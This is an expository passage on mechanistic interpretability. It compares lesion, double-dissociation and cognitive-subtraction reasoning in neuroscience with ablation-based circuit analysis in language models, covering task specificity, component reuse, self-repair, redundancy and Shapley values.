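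These averages suggest a division of labor, though not one between a concrete module and an abstract module. In individual cases, however, random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit, as Malharin and colleagues recount. Two lesions of the same size in the same place could therefore form a double dissociation just because they happened to remove different connections. Plaut concluded that this is a particular problem for studies of single patients.

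Malharin and colleagues tried the same thing in a simpler network with only two layers, one for letters and one for 113 semantic features. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. At every level of damage to the letter-to-meaning connections, most of the 100 simulated patients did worse on abstract words, but some did worse on concrete ones. But damage to the connections within the semantic layer almost always hurt concrete words more. So the double dissociation appeared again at the first site but not at the second, where even this simple network had become specialized for concrete words.

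This is a weak test for a double dissociation, because it compares two scores within each simulated patient. As with the 70% and 30% patients, two such comparisons can give opposite results even when one patient is worse at both tasks. With 100 patients scattered around the line where both scores are equal, a few will also fall on each side by chance. Some modelers argue that small networks exaggerate these chance effects, and that only single dissociations remain in larger networks where processing is spread across all the units. Malharin and colleagues reply, in effect, that neuropsychologists routinely accept one patient of each kind, so the same standard applies to them.

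The philosopher Martin Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, probably gives the fairest verdict. He treats the step from a double dissociation to separate modules as an inference to the best explanation among several, and says that networks like Plaut's added to the explanations to compare. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater is harsher and holds that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, can't reliably uncover cognitive structure. Both views allow that other evidence may support separate systems in some cases. Circuit researchers can collect some of that evidence easily, because they can repeat a random lesion a thousand times and examine the full spread of results, which neurologists can't do with patients.

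### Inferring a process from an active region

Brain scans invite a similar mistake. Language tasks tend to activate Broca's area, so when some new task activates it, researchers may conclude that the new task involves language. Russell Poldrack (2006), in *Can Cognitive Processes Be Inferred from Neuroimaging Data?*, calls this reverse inference, because it runs from the activity to the mental process. He used Bayes' rule to work out how strong it is:

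P(language | active) = P(active | language) × P(language) / P(active)

The denominator covers every way the region can become active, with or without language:

P(active) = P(active | language) × P(language) + P(active | no language) × P(no language)

Poldrack took the rates from BrainMap, a database of published scanning experiments. Broca's area was active in about 19% of the language comparisons and about 8.5% of the others. If the researcher starts with a 50% probability that language is involved, seeing the activity raises it to (0.19 × 0.5) / (0.19 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5), or about 69%, which is some evidence but not much. A researcher who started at 20% would only get to about 36%.

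Other tasks activated Broca's area 8.5% of the time, which limits how strongly activation there implies language. A single scan showing activation would be conclusive if no other task ever activated the area, but it would be no evidence of language if other tasks activated it as often as language does. The 8.5% also depends on which other tasks researchers happened to study with scans.

Circuit researchers make a reverse inference when they find a familiar head in a new circuit and use its earlier role to guess what the new task involves. For example, if the head moved names in IOI, the new task may also involve moving something. The strength of this inference depends on how many other circuits contain the head, and checking that requires finding circuits for several unrelated tasks in the same model.

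### Six tasks, five models and the specificity gap

Li and Subramani built such a collection. Their tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, multiple-choice questions about an object's color (CopyColors), and the easy and challenging parts of ARC, a set of science exam questions. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B.

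For each task, they took 1,000 prompts and scored every part of the model on each one. A prompt's circuit was the top-scoring 10% of parts, and the task's circuit was every part in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts. They scored parts with both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which also multiplies a difference in activation by a slope but uses modified rules to compute the slope. They also used two sizes of unit, whole components (234 to 1,188 per model) and single neurons inside MLP blocks (about 229,000 to 350,000 per model).

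They first tested whether a task's prompts rely on the same parts by measuring what share of each prompt's own circuit belongs to the task's circuit. When the circuits were made of components, the median share was 88.6% for EAP-IG and 78.4% for RelP. When they were made of neurons, it was only 3.9% and 4.5%.

They then asked whether the circuit matters more to its own task than other circuits do. Their specificity gap for a task A is

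gap(A) = (drop on A when A's circuit is ablated) − (average drop on A when each other task's circuit is ablated)

where a drop is a loss of accuracy in percentage points. Here is an invented example with three tasks:

| Drop in accuracy on | Addition circuit ablated | Names circuit ablated | Logic circuit ablated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 80 | 30 | 20 | 55 |
| Names | 60 | 62 | 58 | 3 |
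| Logic | 25 | 35 | 30 | 0 |

For addition, the gap is 80 − (30 + 20) / 2 = 55. For names, it is 62 − (60 + 58) / 2 = 3, so ablating the names circuit hurts that task only slightly more than ablating the other circuits does.

The gap compares different lesions on the same task, which is the comparison a sound double dissociation needs. But it doesn't tell a researcher whether ablating a circuit is safe for other tasks. In the invented table, addition has a gap of 55, yet ablating its circuit also costs the names task 60 points. To see that, one has to read down the column and not along the row. (Averaged over all the tasks, the two ways of reading give the same number, because both use the same entries. In this table it is about 19.)

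These are the actual results, averaged over tasks and models:

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

A task's own circuit was barely more important to it than an unrelated task's circuit when the circuits were made of components, but far more important when they were made of neurons. The neuron circuits, however, contain very little of what the model uses on any one prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, for instance, a prompt's own circuit has about 24,000 neurons, while the average task circuit found with EAP-IG has about 2,200.

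The component circuits also overlapped heavily. Under EAP-IG, the circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with 0.23 between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task. Changing the method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

### How far the low component gaps can be trusted

Some of this overlap comes from the size of the units. In Gemma 2 2B, a circuit with 10% of the components has about 24 of them. The EAP-IG circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 of those. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, whatever the tasks are. In the Gemma models, the circuits for logic and IOI were identical. The other models' EAP-IG circuits contain more heads but still include most of the MLP blocks.

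Ablating nearly all the MLP blocks probably wrecks a model for any purpose, so a gap of zero is then weak evidence about whether a circuit is specific to its task. Smaller circuits would be a fairer test. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the gap widened for at least one task, addition, whose circuit was specific in most models. But from 5% upwards, nearly all EAP-IG component circuits did about as much damage to other tasks as to their own, so damage to the whole model may not fully explain the lack of specificity.

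The RelP figure has a different weakness. Its average gap of 5.4 comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, with gaps of 13.1 and 13.7, while the gaps for the other three models are close to zero. The RelP component circuits also had an average necessity of only 0.11, against 0.56 for EAP-IG, and a circuit that hardly matters to its own task can't show much of a gap.

Addition also stands out in another test. Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into shared parts and parts exclusive to one circuit, this time counting only components that appear in every prompt's circuit. For five of the six tasks, ablating the shared parts did the most damage. For addition, ablating the parts exclusive to its circuit removed 95% of its accuracy but only 25% on the other tasks. So a component circuit can be fairly specific, which makes the low gaps elsewhere harder to attribute to the method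 alone.

IOI was the only task whose neuron circuit could be ablated without changing accuracy. A follow-up on Gemma 2 2B by Li and Subramani, which used sparse autoencoder features as units instead of neurons, suggests why. Ablating the 256 features that recur across IOI prompts did not change accuracy, but ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt. Averaging over prompts had kept what the prompts share, which was mostly their wording.

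On this model, such features behaved much like neurons, although many researchers had hoped they would give circuits that are both stable and specific. The average gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Feature circuits were about ten times smaller than neuron circuits and somewhat more consistent (17.3% against 9.4%, mostly because of the addition task). Component circuits were at least 91% consistent on every task.

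All of this evidence comes from models with at most 4 billion parameters, on tasks with short answers. Larger models may have room for circuits that are both stable and distinct, but nobody has yet shown whether they do.

### Two tasks that share most of their heads

Shared parts can also make a model easier to understand. If a model used a separate circuit for each task, a list of all the circuits would be as hard to understand as the model itself. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, therefore looked for parts that do the same job in two tasks.

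"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" compares indirect object identification (IOI) with a task called Colored Objects in GPT-2 medium. After one solved example, the Colored Objects prompt lists three things, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the color of one of them. The model always named one of the three colors but was right only 49.6% of the time.

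Merullo and colleagues traced both circuits by path patching and found that 25 of the 32 heads in either circuit (78%) were in both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, and later "mover" heads copy an answer from the prompt. The circuits differ mainly in the heads between these two steps. In IOI, inhibition heads steer the movers away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects, "content gatherer" heads pass on which object the question is about, so that the movers can attend to its color.

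The 78% is itself a Jaccard index, and it proves little on its own, because some pairs of unrelated tasks in Li and Subramani's study overlapped even more. Li and Subramani themselves object that studies like Merullo and colleagues' don't separate a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. The two studies' overlaps aren't quite comparable, though, because Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, while MLP blocks made up much of the overlap in Li and Subramani's study.

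Merullo and colleagues also checked two other tasks. Only 4 of the 16 components (25%) in a circuit for naming capital cities also appeared in the IOI and Colored Objects circuits. A circuit for completing a range of years shared 4 of its 18 components with the Colored Objects circuit and 3 with the IOI circuit. But these counts include MLP blocks, which the 78% figure leaves out. Counting only heads, the capitals circuit shares 4 of its 7 (57%), and the years circuit shares 4 of its 9 with the Colored Objects circuit (44%). By the same measure, 25 of the 28 heads in the Colored Objects circuit also belong to the IOI circuit (89%). The contrast remains, but it is smaller than the gap between 78% and 25%.

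The better evidence comes from changing what four heads attend to in Colored Objects. The three inhibition heads are active in this task but spread their attention over all the colors, so they don't help. The fourth, the negative mover head, lowers the score of the repeated name in IOI but does almost nothing here. When Merullo and colleagues forced all four heads to attend to the two wrong colors, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

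The jump in accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because Merullo and colleagues directed the heads' attention to the wrong colors. The negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so directing it to the wrong answers was bound to raise accuracy (on its own, this brought accuracy to 78.1%). The downstream effects are more informative. If inhibition heads do in this task what they do in IOI, the movers should attend less to the wrong colors after this intervention, and they did, by 8.7 percentage points on average. Their contribution to the right answer also roughly tripled. A label taken from one task correctly predicted how other heads would react in another, which is evidence an overlap score can't provide.

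The researchers picked Colored Objects after noticing that it seemed to need a strategy similar to that of IOI, which made overlap more likely. The overlap in heads also shrank in bigger models. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet several of the top IOI heads in GPT-2 XL also acted as movers or negative movers in Colored Objects. The two tasks may therefore share a procedure even when mostly different heads carry it out.

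### General support, reuse or a change of function

A part that appears in several circuits may be something the model always needs. It may perform one operation that several tasks use, or it may do different things in different tasks.

General support best explains at least some of the overlap. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belong to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Li and Subramani suggest that the MLP blocks do work that everything later in the network depends on, such as turning tokens into a usable form, but they didn't test this. One of the three heads sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, whatever the task. Researchers call such a head an attention sink, and we learn little about a task from finding one in its circuit.

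The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson (2010), in *Neural Reuse*, defends the second possibility for brains. He argues that brains routinely put existing circuits to new uses, and he distinguishes a region's working, the operation it performs, from the many uses to which the rest of the brain puts it. On this view, it is a mistake to name a region after a task, but the region still has a stable function, just a more basic one. The mover heads fit this well. They copy names in IOI, colors in Colored Objects and capital cities in the third task, and "copies what it attends to" covers the first two cases without any stretching. (The capitals are a slight stretch, because the word "Paris" isn't in the prompt and the head has to extract it from what the model has stored about France.)

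This reading can be stretched too far, because a vague enough label fits anything. Another of the shared heads in Llama 3.2 3B puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition, 47% on the true and false values in logic, and 47% on the names in IOI. The description "attends to the tokens that matter for the task" covers all three cases, but it comes from looking at the results and would fit almost any useful head.

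The philosopher Daniel Burnston (2016), in *A Contextualist Approach to Functional Localization in the Brain*, doubts that a brain area's function must have a single description. One of his examples is MT, a visual area that textbooks associate with motion. MT also carries information about depth, and Burnston argues that what it represents depends on the context. He would give it several functions, each tied to the conditions in which it holds, instead of one abstract function that covers them all.

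The inhibition heads seem to perform the same operation in both tasks, but with a bad input in one of them. In IOI they respond to a repeated name and help the model. In Colored Objects they attend to colors that have not been repeated, and replacing their output slightly improved the score. That difference alone would favor Burnston, but the repair suggests that their effect on the mover heads stayed the same and that only the signal that directs their attention was missing. The heads that Merullo and colleagues examined therefore mostly support Anderson, although two similar tasks are not a hard test of his view.

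The MLP blocks are harder to classify. The low overlap between neuron circuits suggests that many tasks use the same block but different neurons inside it. If so, the block may be too large a unit to have a single function. It would contain many small mechanisms that happen to be in the same layer, and neither Anderson's nor Burnston's account would need to be true of the block as a whole.

Ablation alone can't decide between these readings, since all of them predict that removing the part does harm. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between showing that a part matters and showing what role it plays. To show the role, it proposes that researchers first state the operation, then derive what should change elsewhere in the network and what should stay the same. The repair experiment did the first half of that. A stricter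 version would settle on the label "copies what it attends to" using IOI, then test that label on a task with no obvious similarity to IOI.

The new task should also have a different kind of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that heads chosen on a symbolic task also affected a version of the task in ordinary language. But both versions ended in a yes or no, so the heads might have served the answer format rather than the reasoning. Similarly, Li and Subramani found that some of the highest overlap under RelP was between CopyColors and the ARC questions, which have little in common except that the model must answer with a letter.

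## Songbird lesions and networks that compensate for lost parts

Researchers often use the size of a deficit to measure how much the damaged part contributes to a task, which is valid only if the rest of the system keeps working as before. The deficit overstates the part's contribution if other parts falter when they lose a familiar input, and understates it if they compensate for the loss. Experiments on songbirds and rats show the first problem clearly, and both problems occur in language models.

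### Songs that fall apart and come back

An adult zebra finch sings its learned courtship song almost identically each time. A brain area called HVC is thought to generate the song's timing. HVC receives input from another area, Nif, but earlier studies found that birds still sing normally after a permanent lesion to Nif.

*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) confirmed this in five birds. The birds did not sing on the first day after surgery, but when they started again on the second day, their songs were much the same as before. The researchers then injected the Nif of five birds with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons. These birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had become unstructured, like the babble of young birds beginning to learn. The same dose just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect,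 so the change in song wasn't caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

To see what happened during the silent first day, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on the same side of the brain with an electric current. In 4 of 11 birds, the current destroyed more than 80% of Nif. HVC's background activity dropped sharply in these birds and recovered over the next few hours. They sang again after a little over an hour on average, and some of their first attempts were badly degraded. Their song was reliably back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during singing was back to normal by the third. HVC's activity initially changed more in birds that lost more of Nif.

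The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for a drink of water. Rats can still do this when first tested 5 to 10 days after losing their motor cortex. But when Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, performance collapsed. The lowest dose in the study was enough to disrupt one of these rats, yet the same rat performed normally ten days after its motor cortex was later lesioned. Stimulating the motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill in five other rats, even though the light was too weak to make a resting rat move.

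### Why silencing one area disrupts another

Neuroscientists usually explain recovery after a lesion by relearning, or by other areas taking over the job. Otchy and colleagues chose these two skills so that they could rule out practice as the cause of recovery. Each animal recovered its own version of the skill without rehearsing it, so the memory of the skill must have survived outside the lesioned area. Suddenly silencing that area still ruined the performance, so the silencing must have disturbed another part of the brain that the skill depends on. In the finches, recordings showed that the silencing disturbed HVC.

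Otchy and colleagues also built a model of how this could happen. In the model, HVC is a chain of neurons in which each group triggers the next, with some extra excitation from Nif. Without that excitation, many neurons no longer reach their firing threshold, so activity travels down the chain more slowly and often stops partway. If each neuron then gradually lowers its threshold until its activity returns to normal, the chain works again. The model predicted that birds would sing more slowly and break off early for a while after a lesion, and they did. The researchers don't claim to have ruled out other mechanisms.

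They call an area permissive for a behavior if the behavior suddenly fails without the area's activity, even though the area supplies none of the essential information. An instructive area supplies information or computation that the rest of the system can't get elsewhere. Nif seems to be permissive for singing but is probably instructive for learning to sing, because young birds need it to learn a song by imitation. Rats likewise need their motor cortex to learn the lever task. Someone who tested only adult birds that already knew their song would find a permanent lesion harmless and might conclude that Nif has nothing to do with song.

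The permanent lesion is therefore not simply the correct version of the experiment. In Reardon (2015), *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, similarly says that the brain operates on several time scales, so any one manipulation may show only part of how it works.

### Replacing a missing activation in a network

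Zero ablation resembles the muscimol injection, because later layers suddenly lose everything a component used to send them, including the part that never changes. Mean ablation removes only the part that varies. The equivalent in a finch would be to silence Nif while supplying HVC with constant excitation at Nif's average level. If Nif is purely permissive, the song should survive.

Miller and colleagues show how the choice of ablation can change the circuit. They examined a tiny network, compiled from a known program, that reads a string of characters and outputs the proportion of x's so far. One edge carries the position of each character to an attention head. The positions are the same for every input, so resample ablation replaces them with identical values, and the edge is left out of the circuit because the output doesn't change. Zero ablation deletes the positions, and the network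 can't compute the proportion correctly without them, so this test includes the edge.

The choice of ablation had already distorted a comparison of discovery methods. Earlier researchers had graded three methods that search with resample ablation against an answer key based on zero ablation, and none recovered the full circuit. When Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to work on edges and used an answer key based on resample ablation, all three got a perfect score.

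The word "permissive" doesn't fit the position edge well, because the network uses the positions in its calculation. Zero ablation can make a component look important when it only keeps later layers in their normal range, while mean ablation can miss a component that supplies a constant the calculation depends on. A researcher who finds that a component matters only under zero ablation could replace its output with a different constant of about the same size. If the network still performs well, the content of the original output probably didn't matter.

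In larger networks, the score depends on the choice of ablation as well as on the circuit. The original 87% for the IOI circuit came from mean-ablating whole heads, sparing each circuit head only at the token positions where it was supposed to act. Miller and colleagues changed these choices one at a time. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and scores also fell when the test treated all token positions alike. Ablating edges gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads. The version that best matches the original hypothesis, with edges at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

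The score even depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the full network has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Computing the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging last. They also found prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full network's logit difference on those prompts was close to zero. The circuit matches the network fairly well on average but not on many individual prompts.

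### Compensation within a second and within a run

An experiment on mice shows how quickly a brain can recover from a disturbance. In the pause before a planned movement, the activity of neurons in the premotor cortex on both sides of the brain predicts the movement. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, silenced one side during this pause. When they stopped silencing it, the activity quickly returned, including the details that specify the next movement. It did not recover when they silenced both sides. They also cut the bundle of fibers that connects the two hemispheres, and found that each side could maintain the activity on its own. The connection therefore isn't needed to maintain the plan, but it allows one hemisphere to restore the plan in the other.

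Other areas may help too. In *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex*, researchers disturbed the same activity through the cerebellum, on both sides at once, and the activity still recovered. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who used a different disturbance, but it suggests that information about the plan may also exist outside the two premotor areas.

Language models compensate as well. The Backup Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit were an early example, and *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found something similar in whole layers while studying how a language model recalls facts. When one attention layer was ablated, another compensated. The models had been trained without dropout, which forces a network to cope with missing parts by randomly switching some off during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

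To measure self-repair, researchers can compare a component's direct effect, which is what it adds directly to the answer's score, with its total effect, which is how much the score falls when they ablate it. In an invented example, a head adds 4 to the logit difference, the other components together add 1, and a late MLP block subtracts 40% of the total it receives. The intact network scores 5 − 2 = 3. Without the head, it scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Ablating the head therefore lowers the score by 2.4 points, and self-repair offsets the other 1.6 points of the head's direct effect.

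In this example, the late block has less to subtract, and no component acts as a backup. McGrath and colleagues found late MLP blocks that do lower the score of the most likely next token. Transformers also rescale the residual stream just before they compute the logits. If a missing head leaves the stream smaller, the rescaling magnifies everything that remains, including other contributions to the right answer. Self-repair therefore doesn't always show that the network contains a backup component.

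Self-repair doesn't always hide the same share of a head's effect, which makes it harder to correct for. According to Hu and colleagues' summary of Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), later components make up for only some of the loss, and the amount varies between inputs.

### Layers that undo each other's work

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that something like compensation also happens without any ablation. The study compared what successive layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. In five of the seven model families examined, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighboring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. Two random lists of the length that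 Llama 3.1 8B uses would almost never have a similarity below −0.1. Layers further apart showed no such opposition.

A negative correlation could have a common cause, so Patrawala and colleagues changed one layer's contribution and measured how the next layer responded. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often wrote some of the missing content back, especially early in the network. They caution that removing a whole layer's output puts the model in an unnatural state, and that the restoration may be ordinary self-repair, unrelated to the corrections.

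The corrections are selective. The next layer canceled many of the strongest directions in a layer's contribution almost completely and amplified others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer outputs several candidate meanings and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context, but they haven't tested this.

If the pattern holds up, a layer can write something that no layer after the next one reads, and ablating the first layer will make it look as if it had written nothing. However, the pattern is absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads in the IOI circuit. GPT-2 has been the main test model for circuits, so researchers should be careful about assuming that newer models handle a missing part the same way.

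### Where the comparison with animals fails

The finches recovered over hours and days because their neurons changed. A language model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so running the damaged network again on the same prompt gives the same result. Any compensation has to come from later layers in the same run, using information that is still available.

Otchy and colleagues could wait until HVC had settled down and then see that adult birds sing without Nif. Researchers studying circuits in artificial networks see only the immediate effect of removing a part. That effect may be too large because later layers are outside their normal range, or too small because those layers have compensated. Both can happen in the same run, and researchers can't separate the two from the final score alone.

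Mean ablation is probably a better substitute for waiting than retraining the damaged network. It supplies the missing background at once and leaves the weights unchanged, whereas retraining would let the network relearn the task, which the experimenters kept the rats and finches from doing. The mice are a closer match for self-repair than the finches, because one hemisphere corrected the other through ongoing activity. But the inhibition ended before the silenced hemisphere's activity was restored, while an ablated head stays ablated for the whole run.

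### When each part can replace the other

The simplest case of redundancy is an OR, where the output appears if part A or part B works, as with the two identical circuits that Wang and colleagues imagined. The output disappears only if both parts are ablated, so a researcher who tests one part at a time might discard both.

Something similar happens in the control of rapid eye movements. Two areas of the monkey brain, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, each connect directly to the circuitry that moves the eyes. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion techniques, reports that losing either area alone causes only temporary trouble, but the trouble lasts if an animal loses both.

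The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit more fairly. To compute it, we start with all parts missing, add them back one at a time, and record how much each one improves the output. A part's value is its average improvement over all possible orders. With two parts there are only two orders. If A comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and B adds nothing. If B comes first, the reverse happens. Each part therefore gets (1 + 0) / 2 = 1/2.

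| Parts working | Output if either part is enough | Output if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each part | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last row shows a limitation of the Shapley value, which is the same whether the parts are substitutes or partners. To tell these cases apart, one can take the output with both parts, subtract the outputs with A alone and with B alone, and add the output with neither. The result is −1 for substitutes, where either part is enough, and +1 for partners, where both are needed.

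Kayson Fakhar and Claus Hilgetag tried Shapley-based lesioning in 2022 on a small artificial network that played an arcade game. They lesioned its elements singly and in combinations, and found that single lesions gave a biased picture of what each element contributed. An exhaustive analysis like this is feasible only for small systems. The 156 components of GPT-2 small form a manageable 12,090 pairs, but about 9 × 10⁴⁶ combinations of all sizes. For larger networks, researchers have to estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orderings of the components.

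### Many circuits for one task

Redundancy also means that a task may have more than one circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that tasks usually do. They searched GPT-2 for what they call sheaves, sets of edges that can perform a task when every other edge is set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for each edge they reused.

On IOI, this produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both gave the right name every time. They share only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges. On the other tasks they tried, pairs of good circuits overlapped by about 5% to 11%.

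Each circuit also seems necessary. When its edges were removed and the rest of the network was left running, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. This seems contradictory, because removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's edges in place, and the second circuit is sufficient for the task. Either the 96 shared edges matter far more than you would expect from their number, or the second circuit only works when the rest of the network is silent.

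There is good evidence for the first explanation. Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times, and only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Yet 20 random sets of edges, each as large as a circuit, would almost certainly have no edge in common. When the researchers intersected circuits until 11 edges were left, the model still got over 90% of the prompts right using only those edges. This suggests that the circuits share a small core that can do most of the task, although Chen and colleagues take the small overlap as a sign that they don't converge on one.

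Chen and colleagues reply that even this core is dispensable. They narrowed the core down to three edges, which form a chain from the input to the first MLP block, then to an attention head in a late layer, and then to the output. These three edges alone score 86.7%. When the researchers prohibited all three, their search no longer found good circuits for IOI as a whole. But it did find good circuits when they split the prompts by the order of the names and searched separately for "Mary and John … John" and "John and Mary … John". Whether the core is indispensable therefore depends on whether the two word orders count as one task or two.

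They also removed the three edges in every combination from the otherwise intact network:

| Core edges removed | Accuracy on IOI |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

This is a slightly larger version of the OR case, since the network needs any two of the three edges. Removing a single edge lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but each edge's Shapley value is about 23 points. This is odd for a chain, where cutting one edge should do as much damage as cutting all three. The accuracy of 31% is also well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged network is biased toward the wrong name. Zero ablation may well have added its own disturbance.

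### Found circuits and circuits made by the search

Chen and colleagues give a general reason to expect many circuits. Each edge adds a little to the score, and a model gives the right answer if the total exceeds some threshold. If 20 edges each added 1 point and the answer required more than 5, any six edges would be enough. There are 38,760 ways to choose six, and two such choices may have no edges in common. GPT-2 has over 32,000 edges, so the number of adequate subsets could be enormous.

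This explains why many circuits can pass the test, but it doesn't show that the model uses them all. Chen and colleagues say that their circuits are active in normal operation and are not just backups. But their main test sets all other edges to zero, unlike normal operation. Selecting a thousand edges out of 32,000 by gradient descent is also a form of training, so the search may sometimes build a solution that the intact network never used.

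The three-edge circuit looks like an example. Its attention head is one of the Negative Name Movers of the original IOI circuit, which lower the scores of the names they attend to. The circuit keeps the edge that supplies the head with content but none of the edges that determine where it attends, so it probably spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. Because John appears twice and Mary once, the head would then lower John's score about twice as much, and Mary, the correct answer, would score higher. But in the intact network, the same head attends mainly to names and makes the correct answer less likely.

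How much circuits overlap also depends on the score used to find them. Chen and colleagues tried another discovery method, Edge Pruning, with two objectives. The least similar pair of IOI circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.064 when a circuit only had to get the task right, and 0.34 when it had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Many subsets of a network can pass a test as easy as choosing between two names, and a more demanding score would rule out some of them.

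### Necessity and sufficiency as evidence

Neuroscientists often present a circuit as "necessary and sufficient" for a behavior. The neuroscientist Alex Gomez-Marin argued in 2017 that treating this as an explanation is misleading at best. He says that manipulating a circuit can establish that a behavior depends on it, but that researchers then tend to claim on that basis that they understand how the behavior comes about.

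The network results support him, and they also show that the two words are stronger than the tests justify. In logic, if A is necessary for an output, nothing can produce the output without A. Neither of Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits is necessary in that sense, because each can do the task with most of the other's edges removed. A successful ablation shows only that performance falls when a researcher replaces particular activations with particular values and leaves the rest of the network free to respond. If performance doesn't fall, the component may still contribute, as A and B do in the OR case.

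A sufficiency test has the opposite weakness. It shows that a circuit can produce the right answers when the rest of the network is silenced or held at its average activity, but those conditions may never occur in normal use.

Researchers can strengthen the tests of necessity and sufficiency with existing methods. For necessity, they can ablate likely substitutes together, or use path patching to measure a head's direct effect without letting other heads compensate. For sufficiency, they can check whether each component does the same thing in the isolated circuit as in the whole network. The three-edge circuit would fail this check if its head does attend evenly to every word, despite the circuit's 86.7% accuracy.

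## Subtracting one condition from another in brain scans and in prompts

Researchers can study a system by taking away part of its task, rather than part of the system as a lesion does. In 1988, Steven Petersen and colleagues did this with positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity. Their volunteers viewed nouns, repeated nouns aloud, or said a verb that went with each noun, such as "eat" for "cake". Each task seemed to add one step to the task before it. Subtracting the viewing scan from the repeating scan should therefore leave the activity needed for speaking, and subtracting the repeating scan from the verb scan should leave the activity needed to think of a related word.

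Neuroscientists call this method cognitive subtraction, and it goes back to the nineteenth-century physiologist Franciscus Donders. He compared people's simple reaction times with their times when they also had to make a choice, and inferred how long the choice took (Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, *Donders is dead*, 2015). Circuit researchers do something similar when they compare a clean prompt with a corrupted one, so they face some of the same objections.

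### When an added step changes the others

Cognitive subtraction assumes that researchers can add a process to a task without changing the existing processes or triggering new ones. This assumption, called pure insertion, could fail in the verb task. Someone who has to come up with a verb may read the noun more carefully than someone who only has to repeat the noun, and researchers would then attribute the brain activity from that extra reading to "thinking of a related word".

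*The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996), by Karl Friston and colleagues, argues that the assumption doesn't hold for the way neurons carry out cognitive processes. In one example, the brain's response to an object depended on whether the person was also naming it. In *Modules and brain mapping* (2011), Friston and Price look back on the early scanning studies and list as "our first misconception" the belief that researchers could link the activity left after subtraction to the added process.

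A little algebra makes the objection precise. Let A be 1 if a picture shows an object and 0 if it shows only a color, and let B be 1 if the person names what they see and 0 if they just look. The activity y of a brain region is then

y = b0 + bA·A + bB·B + bAB·A·B

Here b0 is the baseline, bA is what an object adds when the person just looks, and bB is what naming adds when there is only a color. The interaction, bAB, is the extra activity that appears only when the person names an object. If the researcher replaces objects with colors while the person keeps naming, the activity falls by bA + bAB, which equals bA only if bAB is zero.

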